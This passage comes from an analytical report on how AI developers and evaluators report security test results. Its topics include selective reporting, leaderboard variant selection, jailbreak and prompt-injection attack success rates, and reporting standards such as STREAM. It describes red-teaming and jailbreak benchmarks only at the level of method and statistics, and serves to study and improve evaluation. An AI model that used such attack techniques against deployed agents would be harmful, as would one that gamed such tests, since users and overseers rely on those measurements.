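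In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted hacking. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for every score. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

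All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and reserved the right to act "as appropriate". When a developer says a model stays below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, outsiders can check that claim only if the threshold is specific enough to tell whether a model has crossed it.

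Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions without a clear justification. If there is no log of changes, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company made a sensible revision or backed away from its commitment.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The criteria come from a risk management framework modelled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study cites that framework under the name of Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. He and his co-authors all worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies. The study assesses written commitments, not test results, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

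### Secrecy with a good reason

Some details would help attackers, and a fair survey should not penalise a developer for withholding them. Reed and colleagues counted an item as disclosed if the developer said it had withheld the item for security reasons and a third party vouched for this. The rule works only when the developer admits that something is missing, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the developer left it out to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment.

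Companies do not always need as much secrecy as they might claim. One indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers how a company protects its model's weights from theft, a subject on which secrecy seems easy to defend. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, some of them for the first time because of the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

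The case for withholding details is much stronger for unrepaired software flaws. Anthropic published counts of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, including in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, but withheld the evidence for many of them. A description of a flaw that has no fix yet is close to a set of instructions for attackers, so publishing it puts everyone who runs the software at risk. Withholding it until a repair is available is normal practice in computer security and would be right even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in doing so.

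But readers then have to trust Anthropic's count, and flaws are easy to miscount. Two reports may describe the same flaw. Others may describe code that an attacker can never reach, or a problem that the maintainers already knew about. OpenZeppelin could find the errors in EVMbench's answer key because it could read the code and the description of each flaw. Only a small group of people can check a flaw this way while it remains secret.

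The surveys can record that a developer published a total without the underlying cases, and whether it gave a reason. None of them could establish whether the total is right, because that requires access to the cases or to the maintainers who received the reports.

The justification for secrecy also ends once a fix is out and users have had time to install it. The developer can then identify the flaw, and outsiders can check whether it was real, new and as serious as claimed. Trail of Bits' figures for Patch the Planet are easier to assess because they include the number of changes that maintainers accepted, so someone other than the company making the claim has judged the work.

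Even so, confirming some flaws would not validate the whole count. Maintainers tend to fix the clearest and most serious flaws first, and a developer is likely to showcase its best finds. The flaws that become public early are therefore probably genuine more often than the rest, so the share that proves genuine is more of an upper limit than an estimate for those still undisclosed.

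## Why do organisations report selectively?

A developer that showcases its best finds is behaving like most sellers. Organisations have many possible reasons to report selectively, but there is less evidence that these reasons affect what they publish. Most of that evidence comes from outside computer security.

### Sales, liability and launch dates

Capability results help to sell a model, while risk results seldom do and could show in a lawsuit that the developer knew about a danger. To find out how such considerations affect reporting, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who build, evaluate or govern models, five of them at for-profit companies. One of the five said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look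 bad, so they just don't report anything". The first statement is about which tests a company runs and the second is about which results it publishes, but in both cases readers see only that results are missing.

Fear of liability gives a company a reason to look for its own weaknesses, but it may also make the company reluctant to disclose them. A third company interviewee named compliance and the wish to reduce risk as reasons to run evaluations.

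These interviews are suggestive at best. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and instructed interviewers to show charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation. One researcher chose the quotations. The interviews were about reporting on social impact, such as bias and pollution, so participants were not explaining why organisations leave out security results such as attack success rates.

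The reporting record is somewhat better evidence. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues attribute the fall to changed priorities, because developers had already shown that they could measure these costs. They attribute the thin reporting on privacy partly to a lack of reliable methods. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which used to publish its rate for direct prompt injection. The company clearly had a method, so it must have stopped for some other reason, possibly an innocent one such as finding the test uninformative.

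Commercial pressure can also increase reporting. Developers covered offensive content more consistently than any other subject, and a university interviewee explained that companies fear the embarrassment it causes. Buyers of AI agents have at least as much reason to fear hijacking. Anthropic already uses resistance to attack as a selling point for auto mode. But once a figure helps sell a product, the developer also has a reason to choose the most flattering version.

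Launch dates limit how much a developer can test and write up. Reuel and colleagues found that developers released 87% of their own evaluation results with the model, and that later results tended to be more thorough. OpenAI, for instance, published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model. This pattern is consistent with developers running out of time before a launch, but they also have less to lose from a bad result once newer models have replaced the one they tested. There are few later results, and Reuel and colleagues call the pattern preliminary.

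### Being quoted, and depending on the developer

A developer that publishes a 31.5% attack success rate gives rivals and journalists a number to use against it, while one that claims only "increased resistance" does not. This may help explain why the five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one, though five companies are too few to confirm this.

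The top three places in the index went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers can demand documentation before they sign a contract, whereas consumers rarely ask for any. Chae and colleagues found almost no link between downloads and documentation, so people who download models don't seem to reward it either. Companies still have a good deal of choice despite these incentives. Of the six that the index has scored in all three editions, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025.

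An outside evaluator that depends on the developer for fees or early access has reason to be lenient, because it could lose the next job if its report is harsh. It could do this without falsifying anything, for example by choosing easier scenarios or leaving out an awkward comparison. Experiments on auditors' pay have measured this kind of effect in another industry. For AI security, the evidence is circumstantial. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

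### The argument that silence is bad news

Economic theory shows that, under certain conditions, a seller will reveal everything, including the bad news, even when no law requires it (Grossman, 1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*; Milgrom, 1981, *Good News and Bad News*).

Suppose ten developers have true attack success rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Buyers know this range, but not which developer has which rate. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5%, for everyone. The five developers with rates of 5% or less therefore gain by publishing. The average among the other five is 8%, so the developers at 6% and 7% then gain by publishing too. This continues until only the developer at 10% hasn't published, and buyers can work out its rate.

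Milgrom proves this for a salesman who earns more commission the more he sells. The salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them, but he may not lie. Write θ for the product's quality, x for the salesman's data and r(x) for what he reports. Because he could always reveal x in full, he will choose a vaguer report only if the buyer thinks at least as well of the product after hearing it:

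E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so both sides must have the same average, E[θ]. If the left side were larger for some x, it would have to be smaller for another, which would violate the inequality. The two sides are therefore always equal, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding.

### Where the argument breaks down

Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Neither condition holds for AI security.

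Readers usually don't know which tests a developer has run. If the example instead had two developers at each rate, one that ran the test and one that never did, a silent developer might simply have no result. Buyers who reason perfectly would estimate a rate of about 6.4% for any silent developer, so the tested developers at 6% or less would still publish, but those at 7% to 10% would stay silent. The four worst results would stay hidden among the ten developers with nothing to report. Milgrom mentioned this kind of uncertainty as a promising extension but did not explore it. Economists who later added it to such models also found that full disclosure no longer occurs.

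Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of items, and in equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer corrects for this because he knows how many items exist and assumes the missing ones are no better than the worst he has seen. A reader of a headline figure about an AI model can't make that correction without knowing how many other results there were.

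The argument also assumes that buyers can tell a good result from a bad one, but they often can't because developers' attack success rates come from different tests. Publishing therefore doesn't reliably show which developer is better.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. Developers have to pay for thorough tests, some details would help attackers, and a bad figure may appear in a rival's sales material or a lawsuit. Even modest drawbacks can stop disclosure from spreading far, because a developer only slightly better than the average developer that doesn't publish gains little by publishing.

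Finally, real people may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game in which one player held private information and could disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of AI products rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn a product's true attack success rate.

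### How a 4% rate can become zero

Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published number is correct and nobody intends to deceive. Suppose that 4% of attacks on an agent succeed and a test suite contains 50 independent attacks. The chance that none succeeds is 0.96^50, or about 13%. If the developer runs ten such suites, the chance that at least one records no successful attacks is 1 − (1 − 0.13)^10, or about 75%.

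A team could end up publishing that suite for ordinary reasons. It might treat the first nine as trial runs while it fixes its software, and stop once a result looks right. Or it might investigate every suite with a surprising number of successful attacks and discard those with real faults, but never check the suite that returned zero for faults. Across all ten suites, about 20 of the 500 attacks would succeed, and the chance that none would is roughly one in a billion. Publishing all ten would therefore show that the zero came from chance.

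Statistical caution helps only if the reader knows about the other suites. Zero successes in 50 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8%, by the same method that gives 0.4% for 720 attempts. That bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. But if the developer ran ten such suites and published the best, a system with a true success rate of 5.8% would have at least one suite with zero successes about 40% of the time. A reader who saw only the best result but knew there were ten suites would have to raise the bound to about 10%.

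The example assumes that the ten suites contain different attacks. If they share many attacks, their results will tend to rise and fall together, and the developer will gain less by picking the best result.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with a statistical model that accounts for each opponent's strength. The votes measure user preferences, which have little to do with security, but the same selection problem arises in security evaluations.

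Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on the LMArena leaderboard and could then publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. To measure how much this could help a developer, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

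LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly attributes the gap between the identical copies to noise, since their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. But a developer that publishes its best score benefits from noise. If 27 identical variants had margins this wide, the best would on average score about 20 points above their true level.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, and they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between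 the variants, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. That argument holds only if the variant that wins on the leaderboard is also better elsewhere, and Singh and colleagues argue that developers are instead adapting models to the leaderboard.

LMArena also says that the advantage disappears as users cast new votes after the release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This is a good defence for a leaderboard that keeps collecting data, but a security result in a system card usually comes from tests that ended before the launch, so the advantage from picking the best result stays in the published figure.

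The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues write that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants, and suspect that some of the leaderboard's problems came from gradual concessions to large providers. If so, the evaluator was lenient with companies it rates, but they present this only as a belief. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It said in an earlier reply, which Willison quotes and calls disappointing, that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. That rule doesn't prevent selection, because the developer can look at the private scores before deciding what to release.

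Many of the study's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer comparisons than its competitors. LMArena also has an interest, because it needs developers to keep submitting models.

### Critics select too

A critic can gain attention, clients or academic standing from a damaging result. Few people are interested in a report that a product withstood an attack, and a company that sells defences has little reason to publish one. Both sides in the 1Password dispute had stakes of this kind.

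Selective reporting can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is. Suppose that 1% of attacks on an agent succeed, and 20 researchers each try ten independent attacks. The chance that at least one researcher succeeds is about 87%. If only the successful researchers publish, every published report will show a success rate of at least 10%, which is at least ten times the true rate. This can happen even if every report is accurate and the researchers don't know about each other.

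Selective reporting affects the credibility of attack success rates more than that of individual findings. A developer can't dismiss a working attack by pointing to the critic's motives or unpublished failures, but readers need to know about those failures to judge how often attacks succeed.

Comparisons between products are affected most, because outside evaluators choose which products to examine. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluations concentrate on prominent systems, mainly from the US, followed by China. A little-known agent may have no publicly reported vulnerabilities because nobody has looked for them.

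### Telling selection from honest error

Selective reporting, unlike an honest error, can leave every published figure correct. Telling the two apart therefore requires a record of the tests the organisation ran, such as logs, earlier drafts or an evaluator's full results.

The direction of an organisation's mistakes is weaker evidence of intent. Errors that favour the organisation look suspicious but can be honest, because people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Errors against its interest, such as 1Password's grading mistakes, are more informative.

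If results are missing, it matters whether the organisation applied the same rule to good and bad results. A developer may have a sound reason to discard a test run with faulty software, but not if it kept runs with the same fault that produced good results. An organisation can drop a measure as an ordinary editorial decision before it sees the new result, but dropping it afterwards because the result was worse is selective reporting.

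Even this would not prove that anyone intended to mislead, because that depends on what the people involved knew and believed. Incentives can't prove it either, since careful organisations have the same incentives as careless ones. Readers can correct a figure without knowing the intent behind it. In the example of the ten suites, the bound rises from 5.8% to about 10% whether the team hid the other nine or considered them practice.

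## What should a published result disclose?

Readers can correct for hidden tests only if they know how many were run, and few published results include that number. Several groups have proposed lists of what a report should contain. The lists overlap a good deal, but most focus more on what a model can do than on how well it resists attack.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out the most detailed list, a reporting standard called STREAM with 28 criteria in six groups. The team consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 covers benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

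| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the evaluator tested, with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | How many runs there were and how uncertain the score is |
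| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did, and under what conditions |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria apply only to tests with human graders, some only to tests with automated graders, and some only to tests with a human comparison group. A typical test therefore has to meet between 19 and 23 of them.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and the fuller requirement adds the number of runs and clearly stated figures. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, one point if it also includes all or most of the rest, and zero otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues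 examined came close.

Information counts only if it is in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts but the developer's report doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. This rule is strict, but it spares readers from searching several documents to interpret one number.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that checklists burden evaluators, duplicate work and have seldom been widely adopted. Their alternative, published in June 2026, is software that gathers results published elsewhere and flags missing information. They chose its fields by reviewing 52 papers and interviewing practitioners. The paper is inconsistent about the number of interviews, giving 10 in the abstract and 12 in the main text.

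The software flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, and scores that share a name but aren't comparable. It also identifies whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

Reuel and colleagues applied the software to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This figure comes from a small minority of results, which may not be typical because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first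 score.

The software is less helpful with model versions and unreported runs, two of the details that matter most for security claims. To make results comparable, it treats "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as variants of one name, but "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version and plain "gpt-4" may refer to a different one. The framework behind the software includes pilot runs and preregistration (recording the plan before the test), but the software collects only items that published documents are likely to contain. It can therefore show that a published score lacks a setting, but not that a developer left out a whole test.

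### Government guidance

The US guidance on evaluating language models, NIST's AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is still a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. On 21 June, NIST's page for the document still offered only the draft. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run tests. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

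NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities. According to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by a Princeton group, NIST notes in the draft's introduction that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The group welcomes this and urges NIST to broaden the final version's scope.

The international network of government institutes left a similar gap in its July 2026 guidance (NAAIMES, 2026), which excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards. It also excludes tests of agents, for which it refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST's draft. McCaslin and colleagues likewise warn that STREAM is not sufficient for red teaming. A company that hires people to hijack its agent, as Anthropic did before making auto mode the default, therefore has no ready-made standard in these documents for reporting the result.

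### Errors that peer review let through

Academic papers usually describe their methods more fully than system cards do, but they often have similar problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine common errors in 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers from a team of 15 assessed each paper independently and then discussed their differences.

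Every paper had at least one of the nine errors, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the errors found. The first result is less surprising, since one error was enough and the reviewers could mark an error as likely without proof, for example if the test data had been online before the model's training ended. The low rate of disclosure is more worrying, because many of these errors are hard to avoid but easy to mention.

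Five of the errors each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers:

- test data may have been in the model's training data;
- the input was longer than the model could read, so part of it was cut off;
- the result depended on the wording of the prompt;
- the paper drew conclusions about models it had not tested;
- the paper did not identify the exact model version.

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of some of these errors. When they added 20% of the test data to a model's additional training, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. They also found that about 49% of the vulnerable functions they examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit for the models in such studies, so a model with that limit may have to judge code without seeing the flaw. This error probably matters less now because current models can read much longer inputs,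 but the other four matter as much as before.

A test can avoid all nine errors and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For instance, even an accurate count of how often a model refuses harmful requests may be poor evidence of whether hidden instructions can hijack the model. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks in 445 articles from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences, and offers a checklist for people who design new benchmarks.

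### A benchmark that reports its grader's errors

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reader can learn from good disclosure. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks. The paper describes tests of eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime and hate. Each model received every request in plain form and in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. A group of language models then judged whether the responses broke a written standard.

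The main measure is the "resilience gap", the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, so the gap was 7.57 percentage points. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the graders may have misread their answers. Maple and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which.

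They also disclose several problems that a reader could not otherwise find. They left one of the 12 attacks out of the results because the grader could not handle it. They lost two of the ten models they had selected when a hosting service changed its catalogue. One attack used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and that model was also tested, so its gap may be too large.

Because the selection rules are public too, readers can question the comparison between small and large models. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, while the five large ones averaged slightly below zero if each model counts equally. But the large class includes Gemma 4 31B, even though the small class covers models of up to 31 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Moving that model to the small class would lower the small-class average to below 16 points. Maple and colleagues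 rightly call the difference between the classes preliminary.

They also publish the grader's error rates, which very few evaluators do. Compared with human labels, the grader passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. However, these rates cannot both hold for the benchmark's own results. If p is the true share of unsafe responses, the grader should report this share as unsafe:

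0.836p + 0.379(1 − p) = 0.379 + 0.457p.

A grader that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses would report 37.9% as unsafe even if every response were safe. The reported share under attack was only 18.65%, so the grader must have wrongly flagged fewer than about 19% of the safe responses, unless it missed most of the unsafe ones.

The likely reason is that the labelled responses differed from those in the benchmark. The team measured the error rates on a separate set of 859 responses, built from 15 requests and 10 attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one person labelled each of the rest. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the main result. That correction would require the evaluator to check the grader on a random sample of the responses behind the published score.

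### Ten things to state

The following minimum list combines what these proposals have in common with the details that were at issue in the disputes of 2026.

1. Threat model: who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what counts as success.
2. Model version and safeguards: the exact version, and which protections were active.
3. Harness: the tools, instructions, settings and spending limits.
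4. Attempts: the number of scenarios, the attempts at each, and the denominator of every rate.
5. Grader: who or what judged success, and how often it was wrong on a sample of these results.
6. Uncertainty: a margin of error that takes account of repeated attempts at the same scenario.
7. Exclusions: what the evaluator left out, why, and whether it decided before seeing the results.
8. Contamination and cheating: what the evaluator checked for, and how it scored the cases it found.
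9. Funding: who paid, who chose the test, and who could approve the text.
10. Unreported runs: how many other rounds, versions or settings the evaluator tried.

STREAM covers the first six fairly well. For uncertainty, NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, demonstrates a suitable statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method, generalised linear mixed models, can separate differences between questions from chance differences between runs. Counting ten attempts at one scenario as ten independent results mixes up these two sources of variation.

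The proposals are weaker on the last four items. STREAM requires evaluators to explain how they chose a subset of questions, which covers some exclusions, but it has no criterion for contamination or cheating. The framework behind Evaluation Cards includes both contamination and gaming of the test. STREAM requires disclosure of the graders' affiliations and the developer's role in building the test, but not of who funded the test.

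Unreported runs are the largest gap. STREAM requires disclosure of the number of runs behind a score, the results under any major alternative conditions, and whether the evaluator registered in advance what would change its conclusion. But a developer could answer all of this truthfully and still omit nine earlier rounds with less flattering results if it regarded them as practice.

### The list applied to Claude Opus 4.8

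VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's browser evaluation of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. This result is a good test of the list because it is more detailed than most. The right-hand column lists the questions a reader cannot answer from these figures alone. To satisfy a rule like STREAM's, Anthropic would have to answer them in the same document as the figures.

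| Item | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Professional testers attacked a browser agent | What they knew about the safeguards, and which harms counted |
| Version and safeguards | Opus 4.8, with and without browser safeguards | Whether it was the released version, and which safeguard stopped the attacks |
| Harness | The agent worked in a browser | Its instructions, permissions and limits |
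| Attempts | 1,290 (129 environments, ten tries at each) | How many environments had at least one success |
| Grader | Nothing | Who or what judged success, and how accurately |
| Uncertainty | Enough counts for a rough estimate | How far successes clustered in a few environments |
| Exclusions | Nothing | Whether Anthropic dropped any attempts or environments |
| Contamination and cheating | Nothing | Whether the model had trained on similar attacks |
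| Funding | Anthropic published the result | Who hired the testers, and whether they could publish on their own |
| Unreported runs | Nothing | How many earlier rounds or safeguard versions there were |

The missing count of environments where at least one attack succeeded could change how readers judge the result. With safeguards, 0.5% of 1,290 attempts is six or seven successes. They could all have come from one environment or each from a different one, so attackers got through in somewhere between 0.8% and 5.4% of environments. Without safeguards, there were about 406 successes. Since each environment allowed only ten attempts, these came from at least 41 environments (32%) and possibly from all 129. For a company building its own browser agent on this model, it matters a great deal whether persistent attackers got through in a third of the environments or in all of them. Anthropic could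 answer that by publishing the count.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Openness is risky because attackers can copy published attacks, and developers can train their models on published tests, raising scores without making the models safer. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have almost no protection against becoming useless over time.

But neither risk applies to most of the ten items. Attackers gain nothing from knowing the number of attempts, the grader's error rate, the margin of error or who funded the evaluation. Publishing the text of a successful attack is dangerous, and publishing a detailed description of the safeguards may be too. A developer can withhold both and still report how many attacks it tried, so security is not a good reason to publish an attack success rate without that number.

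The objection is more convincing for very detailed results. A table of which model helps most with weapons, and under which type of attack, would show a criminal where to start. If a model's weights are public, its publisher can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues therefore publish each model's overall result but combine all eight models when they break results down by hazard or type of attack. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed.

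MLCommons reached a different view on disclosing results for child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts advised it that separate results for each model would be useful to organisations working against such exploitation, and it expects to publish them later. It requires results this sensitive to come with margins of error, which it can't yet provide because its grader isn't accurate enough. How much to disclose therefore depends on the hazard, who could use the results and how reliable they are.

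Secrecy also has drawbacks. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, partly to control who kept copies of its prompts. A company that hosts its own closed model could record the prompts during the test, and its terms of service may forbid such attacks anyway. The benchmark therefore leaves out closed models such as Claude, which many buyers want to compare. And because MLCommons does not name the attacks it used, outsiders can't tell whether a low share of unsafe responses means that the models are robust or that the attacks were weak.

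### Ways to prove something without publishing it

Several techniques let evaluators withhold material that is dangerous or could lose its value as a test if published, while giving outsiders some way to check it. Each technique solves only part of the problem.

*Public summaries with controlled access to detail.* STREAM requires a third party, such as a government institute, to vouch for withheld details, and Reed and colleagues applied this rule. MLCommons gives only authorised auditors and researchers access to its attacks, prompts, responses and human labels. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack software under this arrangement. That is useful, but a reviewer with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing.

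An evaluator can publish the questions but withhold the answers, as Amazon Web Services does with its Deception Benchmark, so that developers can't train on the answer key. Developers can still write their own answers, and repeated scoring gradually reveals the official ones, because a participant can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score goes up. The evaluator therefore needs to limit submissions. It can also keep the questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

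*Marker strings.* Some benchmarks, such as EVMbench, include a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. The string can also help show whether they did. If a model can complete it from the first few characters, the model has probably trained on a file that contained it. If the model can't, that proves little, because someone may have copied the questions without the string, or the model may have learned the content but not the string. The marker also keeps files out of training data only if developers filter for it.

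*Cryptographic commitments.* A hash function turns any document into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter produces a different fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same one. Before a test, the evaluator publishes

h = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function, m is the private document and r is a long random number. The document could be a set of attacks, a test plan or a prediction. The random number stops outsiders from guessing short documents and checking their guesses against h. After the test, the evaluator reveals m and r to the public or to an auditor, who recomputes h and confirms that nobody has changed the document.

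Such a commitment would have shown what 1Password's researchers expected before they tested AI patches, without revealing their hypothesis in advance. But it doesn't prevent selective reporting, because an evaluator could commit to ten sets of attacks and later reveal only the one with the best result. To rule this out, outsiders need to know how many commitments the evaluator made, for instance from a public register, or the evaluator needs to list every planned run in a single document. Even then, the evaluator could run unregistered tests.

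### What disclosure costs small groups

A disclosure list that a large developer can complete in an afternoon might keep a small research group from publishing at all. That would be a serious loss, since small groups do much of the independent checking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this by designing STREAM to require little work beyond what a rigorous test already involves. They wrote model answers for each criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough.

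The model answers describe expensive tests. One describes a hypothetical test in which 15 experts are each paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours. This would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses, more than the roughly $16,000 that 1Password spent on AI models for its entire patch study. Another answer describes six researchers working full time for eight weeks to get the best performance out of a model.

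STREAM does not require a human comparison group, however. An evaluator can get full credit for that criterion by explaining why it has none, for instance by giving the estimated cost. The same approach works for the ten items. "We did not check for contamination" takes one line and is much more useful to a reader than silence. Most of the other items are numbers or facts that the evaluator already has. The main exception is the grader's error rate, which requires people to label a sample, but even a hundred labelled responses would give a rough estimate.

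Automation could reduce the work further. Evaluation Cards accepts incomplete records and fills in many fields from existing sources. Some of those sources use a language model to write benchmark descriptions. Although these descriptions are checked for factual consistency, a small group would still need to look for mistakes in the record of its own work.

### A complete report of a weak test

Good reporting can also make a weak test look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the test it describes is highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. This mistake is easy to make because STREAM scores reports, and a high total looks like a good grade for the model.

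For example, AgentDojo's standard attacks had a near-zero success rate against one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. An evaluator could have reported that rate and stated all ten items accurately. An expert might have noticed from the threat model that the attackers never adapted, but a buyer who only checked that the report was complete would have missed it.

It would help to put a sentence beside the headline figure saying what the test cannot show, such as "these attackers did not adapt to the defence". Adding more items to the form would not solve the problem. AISI stated such a limit when it restricted its claim about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks. Similarly, STREAM's criterion on threat relevance gives full credit only if evaluators note any major differences between the test and real conditions. But a report that leaves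 these out loses only half a point, the same as one that gives a confidence interval without the number of runs, although the first omission can mislead readers far more.

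## What would rules on citing and correcting results add?

Even a complete report helps only the people who read it, and most people see a security score in a headline, an advertisement or someone else's paper. A "citation requirement" could mean that researchers must cite earlier work on their subject, or that anyone who quotes a score must identify exactly which result it is. The second requirement would have prevented more of the confusion of 2026.

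### Citing earlier research

On 22 September 2026, Hussain argued for the first duty, using 1Password's patch study as the example. Hussain and other researchers had dismissed the study as "slop" in August and moved on. Hussain wrote about it only after seeing that it had spread into news coverage and security teams' plans.

The argument is that a paper presented as research should meet the obligations of research, whereas a blog post can share observations without claiming scientific authority. 1Password claimed in its paper that there was "very little prior work" in the area and described comments from three people in the industry as peer review. The paper cited 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts, plus a web comic. By Hussain's count, the PatchBench paper, which appeared the following month, has 73 references, mainly to academic research. Hussain adds that failing to cite prior work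 hurts academic groups in particular, since they have no press office to make up for the lost attention.

Comparing 19 references with 73 doesn't show much, because authors can pad a reference list and a short list can contain everything that matters. Hussain accepts that a citation count does not measure rigour and calls it only a "useful proxy" for whether researchers know their field. Hussain also asserts that the team had not read *Chasing Shadows*, the review of errors in security research, but a missing reference cannot prove that.

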